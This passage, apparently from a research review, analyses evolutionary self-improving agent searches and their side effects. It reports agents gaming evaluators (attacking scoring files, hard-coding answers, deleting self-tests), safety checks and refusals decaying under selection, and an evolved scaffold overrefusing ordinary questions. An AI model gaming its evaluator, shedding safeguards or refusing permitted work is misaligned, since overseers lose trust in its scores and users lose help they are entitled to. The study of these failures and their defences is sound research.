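Mathematical verifiers can often be made exact. In the earlier example, suppose the function's slope is also guaranteed never to be steeper than 10. Every point is within 0.005 of a checked point, so the function can be at most 0.05 lower there than at the checked point. If it is at least 0.05 at every checked point, it can't be negative anywhere. The function that fooled the simpler verifier has a slope of up to about 314, so it would fail. An evaluator can stop the trick with the list by having the program write out its answer as plain numbers and then counting them itself.

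Each of these checks deals with a flaw that somebody has thought of. AlphaEvolve's users said that closing loopholes took a lot of effort. They often ran a short experiment to expose the next loophole before starting a longer run. Some also cross-checked results with a second score, such as the number of violated constraints.

Protecting the evaluator's files guards against a whole class of tricks. In Harmony Harness, agents run in a container that has no network access and never contains the reference solutions or held-out tasks. The search may rewrite any part of the agent, but the system saves the scoring files before each edit and restores them afterwards, so the search can't change how the agent is scored.

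The agents' self-tests need a different kind of protection, because the search can rewrite them along with the rest of the agents' code. The easiest way to avoid failing a test is to delete it, so a script rejects any child that lacks one of its parent's named tests.

Yu and colleagues provide good evidence that file protection is necessary, since the agent attacked the scoring file as soon as they removed the protection. But file protection was not sufficient, because the insecure agent with the perfect score appeared while all the protections were in place.

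### Hiding the scoring code

A model that can't see how the evaluator works has less information to use in exploiting it. The comparison by Zhang and colleagues supports this, but agent 114 exploited its evaluator even though the checking functions were hidden. An agent can still learn about an evaluator from its instructions, its scores, or parts of the evaluator that remain in its own code.

Hiding information also makes feedback less useful, since GEPA gained most where the feedback named the missing documents. A reasonable compromise might be to describe the failure without revealing the check that detected it. For example, the feedback could state that the code writes past the end of a block of memory without including the evaluator's exact attack. However, the perfect score in Harmony Harness came from a version that showed the raw output, although that version also had a different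 acceptance rule.

### Reviewing variants before they reproduce

A language model can look for exploits too. AlphaEvolve's interface includes a critique agent that checks a planned experiment against a list of known exploits before the search begins. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes the agent as effective against common exploits, but new ones still emerged regularly during the runs. Because the agent reviews the setup, it can't catch exploits that emerge later.

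Harmony Harness has a reviewer that reads the difference between a parent variant and its child, along with the reason for the change, and estimates the risk that the edit fits only the search tasks. The system rejects the child if the estimated risk is above a set limit. Yu and colleagues don't show the reviewer the records of the parent's failures, because it could use them to justify almost any edit.

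Yu and colleagues designed a test of this reviewer. They copied five real child agents several times and planted a single edit in each copy. Eleven kinds of edit were harmful, from naming specific tasks in the code to blocking any code that the sample attack might reach, even if this broke the program. Four kinds only looked suspicious, such as naming a general-purpose tool after the benchmark. Because each copy has only one edit, the test can show which flaws the reviewer misses and how often it rejects useful changes. But they give no detection rates, so the reviewer's value is still unknown.

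Even an accurate reviewer would let some exploits through. Suppose 20 of 1,000 children contain an exploit, and the reviewer catches 90% of them while wrongly rejecting 5% of the rest. It would reject 18 children with exploits and 49 without, and two with exploits would enter the archive. Because their scores are inflated, those two could still produce a large share of later variants. Selection will also favour exploits that the reviewer tends to miss, since the reviewer is now effectively part of the evaluator. A reviewer based on the same model that writes the edits may share its blind spots, so Yu and colleagues planned a comparison with a reviewer from another model family.

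### Held-out checks

Testing on new tasks is the best-supported way to detect hard-coded answers. Yu and colleagues used two held-out sets of 30 tasks, one with the types of crash that the search had seen and one with unfamiliar types. The table shows the average percentage of tasks on which the agent's code was secure over three runs:

| Agent | Search tasks | New tasks, familiar crashes | New tasks, unfamiliar crashes |
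|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 56.7% | 66.7% | 46.7% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 76.7% | 66.7% | 46.7% |
| Harmony Harness | 93.3% | 93.3% | 66.7% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine's 20-point gain disappeared on both held-out sets. Harmony Harness kept 20 points of its 36.6-point gain on unfamiliar crashes and more than two thirds of it on familiar ones.

Yu and colleagues credit an operator called "generalize" with keeping hard-coded assumptions out of their runs. It finds details that are true only of the current benchmark and either replaces them with a general method or moves them into files that the agent loads only for that benchmark. Their test of the operator used only six search tasks, and adding it led to one more solved task in each of two comparisons. This result doesn't show whether the operator removes hard-coding. Testing that would require comparing held-out scores with and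 without it.

A held-out set can't expose every exploit, because the new tasks usually have the same evaluator. An agent that removes the detection markers would avoid detection on any task, and a policy that keeps the whole cache would do well on any prompt. To catch these exploits, researchers need a different measurement, such as a count of the tokens kept or a separate log of tool calls. They also have to keep the held-out results out of the search. If they use those results to choose parents, or restart the search until the results look good, selection can favor variants that exploit the held-out check as well.

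People can't read every variant in a large search, but they can read the winner and any variant whose score rises unusually fast. Agent 114 would have stood out for reaching a perfect score in two edits, and the insecure agent for scoring 100% when its ancestor had scored below 50%. An exploit that raised the score by only a few points would be much easier to miss.

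## Costs, lost abilities and other side effects of selection

An evaluator can work as intended and still not measure most of what an agent does. One that only counts repaired bugs doesn't record how much each repair cost, whether the agent asked before deleting a file, or how well the agent would do other jobs. These can all change during a search even if no variant exploits the evaluator.

### Why unscored traits change

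Some unscored traits spread because they accompany a change that raises the score. Suppose a child of agent D puts its repair routine inside `for attempt in range(3):`, so that it tries again when a repair fails. It fixes more bugs, so it has more descendants, which inherit both the retry loop and the higher running cost that the evaluator doesn't score.

Other traits spread by *hitchhiking*. The controller copies whole programs, so anything in a successful variant can spread along with the useful change. In EvoTrace, the dataset collected by Pelleriti and colleagues, one edit to a program for spacing out points deleted a final round of random moves, cut the number of restarts from 35 to 25, lengthened each one from 250,000 steps to 280,000, and adjusted two temperature settings. The score rose by 0.067. One of these changes may have produced the whole gain, but a child of this program would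 inherit all of them.

A trait *decays* when it disappears because nothing selects for it. Suppose D's file tool contains the line `if outside_project(path): ask_user(path)`, and none of the 20 bug reports involves a file outside the project. An edit that rewrites the tool may drop this line, and the child will still score as well as its parent. Copying preserves code exactly, so the rate of decay depends on how often edits damage the unused part. If each edit has a 3% chance of removing the check, a lineage has a 14% chance of losing it after 5 edits and a 78% chance after 50.

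Researchers can tell these cases apart by undoing changes and retesting the agent. If removing the retry loop lowers the score, the loop helped. If restoring an old setting makes no difference, the new setting was probably a hitchhiker. If restoring the lost check leaves the score unchanged, decay is a good explanation for its loss.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on eight evolved agents in *Beneath the Surface*. They divided each agent's changes into two components and added each component separately to the starting agent. In six cases, the evolved agent was more reliable than the starting agent with either component alone, so both components probably contributed.

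One of the exceptions shows how hard hitchhikers are to identify. A MiniSWE agent evolved by HyperAgents succeeded in 32.6% of its attempts at the banking tasks, up from 27.4% for the starting agent. With only the first component, the agent succeeded in 34.4% of attempts, and with only the second, 32.0%. Undoing either one would therefore lower the score slightly or not at all, so both would look like hitchhikers, even though undoing both would lower the score by about five points. The two components may have fixed some of the same problems.

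### Tasks gained and lost

Each of the sixteen searches in this study produced an agent that solved some tasks its starting agent had never solved in eight attempts. Each new agent also failed all eight attempts at some tasks the starting agent had solved at least once. The gains ranged from 1 to 15 tasks and the losses from 2 to 10. Reliability (the share of attempts that succeeded) rose in eleven searches, and coverage (the share of tasks solved at least once) rose in ten. In four searches, one measure rose while the other fell.

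The same MiniSWE agent, from the ninth generation of its search, had these results:

| Measure | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability on the 97 banking tasks | 27.4% | 32.6% |
| Tasks solved at least once | 53 | 56 (13 gained, 10 lost) |
| Average cost per attempt | $0.78 | $0.82 |
| Reliability on another customer-service benchmark, τ²-bench | 84.0% | 84.8% |
| Coverage on τ²-bench | 96.2% | 95.9% |

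The search itself cost $867. Reliability rose by about 7 points on the 50 training tasks and 8 on the 20 validation tasks, but hardly changed on the 27 test tasks.

Some of this turnover must be luck. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt will solve it at least once in eight attempts 57% of the time. With 20 such tasks, testing the same agent twice would show about five tasks gained and five lost. The gains and losses in all sixteen agents are therefore weak evidence of lost abilities. Running the starting agent for another eight attempts per task would show how much turnover to expect from luck.

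The largest changes on single tasks are more convincing, especially where the records show what went wrong. The starting MiniSWE agent solved one banking dispute in seven of eight attempts, but the agent evolved by A-Evolve solved it three times and the one evolved by GEPA solved it once. In the attempts that Wang and colleagues inspected, both evolved agents filed the dispute with the wrong date for when the customer noticed the problem. Another evolved agent stopped after opening a checking account, though the customer had also asked for a savings account and a transfer of funds. Successes on that task fell from five to none.

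Evolution also fixed mistakes of this kind. On a database-recovery task, the starting Codex agent destroyed the original log while inspecting it and never succeeded. Its descendant copied the log first and succeeded seven times.

Not all of these changes come from selection. HyperAgents, A-Evolve and GEPA use scores to choose parents, but Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE) always builds on its newest usable agent, whatever its score. The four AHE agents still lost between three and six tasks each, so edits can evidently help with some tasks and harm others without any competition between parents. Selecting on the average score doesn't prevent such losses when the gains are larger.

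### The cost of more reliable agents

Eight of the eleven agents that became more reliable cost 1% to 26% more per attempt than their starting agents. The other three cost 9% to 17% less. All three were MiniSWE agents on command-line tasks, where the search could edit the agent's source code.

An agent that costs more per attempt may still cost less per success, which is the average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. Five of the eight agents that were more expensive per attempt than their starting agents were cheaper per success. The MiniSWE agent in the table cost about $2.51 per success, compared with $2.84 before evolution. But the cost per success of a Codex agent evolved for the command-line tasks rose from $1.27 to $1.52, because its cost per attempt rose 25% while its reliability improved by less than three points.

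In all four methods, the initial rules for choosing parents ignored cost. A change that made every attempt more expensive could therefore spread if it helped the agent solve one more task, while halving the cost without solving more tasks gave no advantage.

### Performance on other tasks

Ten of the sixteen agents became more reliable on the test tasks, which the searches never used. Results on different benchmarks were more mixed. Wang and colleagues tested the banking agents on τ²-bench, which covers shops, airlines and telephone companies, and the command-line agents on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks.

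Coverage on τ²-bench fell for seven of the eight banking agents, but by at most one point, which could be noise. The starting agents had already solved at least 96% of the tasks. On DeepSWE, coverage rose for seven of the eight command-line agents. The largest rise was from 77.0% to 85.0%, for a Codex agent that solved nine more tasks at least once but became less consistent on others. Its reliability stayed almost the same (45.1% before and 45.0% after).

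The MiniSWE agents all became slightly more reliable on τ²-bench and slightly less reliable on DeepSWE. The searches therefore produced some general improvements, but gains on the original benchmark poorly predicted gains on other benchmarks.

EvoTrace provides a stricter test, because the new cases came from the same problems. Its ten programming-contest problems have public tests, which guided the searches, and private tests, which the contest organisers use for judging. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the successive best programs from 30 combinations of framework and problem on the private tests:

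| Framework | Combinations scored | Better on both sets of tests | Better on public tests but worse on private ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The paper's text says that two of the four frameworks overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, but by these counts, which come from its appendix, three did. In the remaining twelve combinations, the private score didn't change. Six of the nine losses were at most 200 points on the contest's rating scale, some only a few points, but others were severe. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 points on the private tests even though its public score had improved, while OpenEvolve gained 1,606.

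This can happen even when the public tests are correct. A program's constants may suit the maps or orders in those tests, and selection can't favour a version that would do better on other cases. With so few runs per framework, the counts don't show which one overfits least.

### Longer programs

Programs can also grow when nobody selects for length. In EvoTrace's mathematical runs, the final best program typically had 1.33 times as many lines as the starting program and 1.70 times as many numbers written into the code. In the contest runs, which began with much longer programs, both ratios were about 1.0.

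Some of the growth probably helped. Edits that added a component were 1.21 times as common in the lineages of the final programs as among edits in general. But language models may also tend to add code even when that doesn't improve the score, and later programs inherit the additions. Comparing the winning lineages with discarded programs of the same generation would help separate these causes. Selection for a better score doesn't always make code longer, as the contest programs show.

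### Loss of refusals

An agent's tendency to refuse harmful requests is the most worrying trait to lose, because ordinary benchmarks contain no such requests. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured safety in agents that changed themselves by training their own models, storing memories, collecting tools, or rearranging their workflow (the sequence of steps that produces an answer).

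In the first three sets of experiments, agents accumulated changes without competing against other variants, so the results bear on self-modification but not on selection. Safety could still decline a lot. A coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B initially refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code, but only 54.4% after it had stored strategies from three rounds of ordinary bug fixing. A customer-service agent behaved safely until it happened to grant an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. Since safety can fall this far without selection, a fall during an evolutionary search doesn't show that selection caused it.

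The workflow experiment did include selection. It used AFlow, which tests many workflows and uses their scores to decide which ones to develop further. The search began with a single call to Qwen2.5-72B, a model from 2024, and ran for 20 rounds on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks. Shao and colleagues then took the best-scoring workflow and gave it requests for harmful code:

| Measure | Starting workflow | Evolved workflow |
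|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Requests that produced the harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The winning workflow, which looked harmless, generated three solutions and then combined them in a step that tended to select the most detailed one. In one case, that step selected a program that communicated with an attacker's server instead of one that only printed a message.

This drop in refusals looks more like a side effect of a useful trait than like decay. Suppose each of the three solutions independently has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the workflow refuses only if all three do. It would then refuse 4.8% of requests, close to the 5.6% that the researchers measured. The match may be partly coincidence, because a model that refuses a request once is likely to refuse it again. But a programmer who wrote the same workflow by hand would probably also see fewer refusals.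 Selection found and kept a workflow with this effect. The experiment had no control that built workflows without selection, so it can't show how often such a workflow would arise by chance.

Telling the combining step to pay attention to safety raised refusals only to 13.1%.

### Evolving scaffolds for safety

*AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) made safety part of the selection. The system evolves scaffolds in which several copies of a language model work together. It starts with seven scaffolds designed by people, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes ten new ones in each of 20 generations. The system groups scaffolds with similar code and picks parents from each group's *Pareto front*. A scaffold is on the front if no other scaffold in the group beats it on one measure without doing worse on another.

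In "blue" mode, the two measures are a capability benchmark and a safety score, for which a language model judges the answers to 100 attack prompts. Rosser and Foerster ran a separate search for each of three capability benchmarks, then tested the scaffolds on held-out questions. They also measured helpfulness on ordinary questions, which the searches didn't use for selection. All figures are percentages:

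| Capability benchmark | Scaffold | Capability | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | Most capable | 79.0 | 46.4 | 88.0 |
| DROP | Safest | 62.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | Most capable | 85.2 | 54.0 | 81.2 |
| MMLU | Safest | 84.0 | 84.4 | 76.0 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | Most capable | 39.2 | 52.0 | 57.6 |
| GPQA | Safest | 31.2 | 95.2 | 49.6 |
| GPQA | Best balance | 36.8 | 49.2 | 86.8 |

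The starting scaffolds scored 18.0% to 40.8% on safety and about 86% on helpfulness. Rosser and Foerster report an average safety improvement of 79.4% relative to the best starting scaffold, so a rise from 40.8% to 86.0% counts as an improvement of 110.7%. The three gains behind the average were about 45, 44 and 8 percentage points.

Rosser and Foerster also say that the search maintained or improved capability. That is fair for MMLU and GPQA, but the safe scaffold on DROP scored 62.0%, compared with 78.0% for the best starting scaffold. The safest scaffold on GPQA answered "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" to questions outside its field, which made it look safe and almost halved its helpfulness. They noticed this only because they measured helpfulness separately, and they excluded such scaffolds from their average.

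In blue mode, both selection and the mutation instructions favoured safety. The instructions included ways to make scaffolds safer, so edits could have raised safety even if the system had picked parents at random. Another mode selects only for capability, but it also omits the safety instructions, so a difference in safety between the two modes could come from either change. A third mode rewards unsafe answers, and it produced scaffolds that were weak against attacks. This result shows what selecting for unsafe answers can do, but it doesn't show the effect of leaving safety out of the score.

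*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites the 79.4% figure as evidence that a scaffold's design affects safety. Its own experiment compares six models answering directly and through three scaffolds, so it doesn't repeat the evolutionary search.

### Adding the missing traits to the score

One response to these side effects is to score the traits that matter. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* proposes adding safety tests to the benchmarks that each agent must pass before it can write the next one. Its system already includes speed and cost in the score. AgentBreeder's safety scores rose substantially, which suggests that this approach can work, but extra objectives have drawbacks of their own.

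Testing agents for safety adds computation to a search. In AgentBreeder, testing 200 new scaffolds on 100 attack prompts each adds about 20,000 answers to a run, and another model has to judge them.

Someone must also decide how much of one trait to give up for another. Rosser and Foerster picked their best scaffolds by adding the capability and safety scores. On DROP, this favored a scaffold that scored 40 points higher on safety but 17 points lower on reading. A user who needed reliable reading might prefer the other scaffold.

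A Pareto front postpones that decision, but selection weakens as objectives are added. Among 100 variants whose scores on different objectives are unrelated, only one is best when there is a single objective. On average, about 5 are on the front with two objectives, 14 with three and 28 with four. The controller then treats many mediocre variants as equally good parents.

Another approach is to reject any child that loses too many of its parent's abilities. Wang and colleagues tested such a rule on 16 pools, each containing four agents from one search. To enter the archive, an agent had to beat the current best on average, and its losses on individual tasks could average no more than 5 percentage points across all tasks. The rule kept the pool's best agent in only 6 of the 16 pools, compared with 15 under the search methods' original rules. Most of the original rules admitted every agent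 whose tests had finished, so they were unlikely to reject the best one.

Noise probably made the stricter rule too harsh, because the rule judged each agent on two attempts at each of 19 or 20 tasks. If an agent has an even chance of solving each of 6 tasks out of 20 and always gets the same result on the rest, an exact copy would show an average loss of 5.6 points by chance alone and would often fail the test. More attempts would reduce this problem but raise the cost of the search again.

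Wang and colleagues' own method, Audit-Guided Evolution, uses lost tasks only to break ties between top-scoring parents. It also admits a child that merely matches its parent's score if the child is cheaper. Ties should be common, because one attempt at each of 20 tasks allows only 21 possible scores. The four resulting agents lost between one and five tasks each, and three were cheaper to run than their starting agents. They were also more reliable than the agents from all four earlier methods. But the tie-breaks may have contributed little to these results, because the new method also changed the diagnosis and mutation steps. Wang and colleagues also ran it only once per setting, on the benchmarks they had used to design it.

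Adding traits to the score also requires someone to think of them in advance. For safeguards, it may be better to put the code where the search can't change it. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) warns that an agent may remove safety restrictions written into its own scaffold, and recommends keeping those restrictions outside the scaffold. In the invented laboratory, the operating system could block deletions outside the project folder, so losing the check in D's file tool would not put those files at risk. This works for permissions, which another program can enforce, but is much harder for a tendency to refuse harmful requests.
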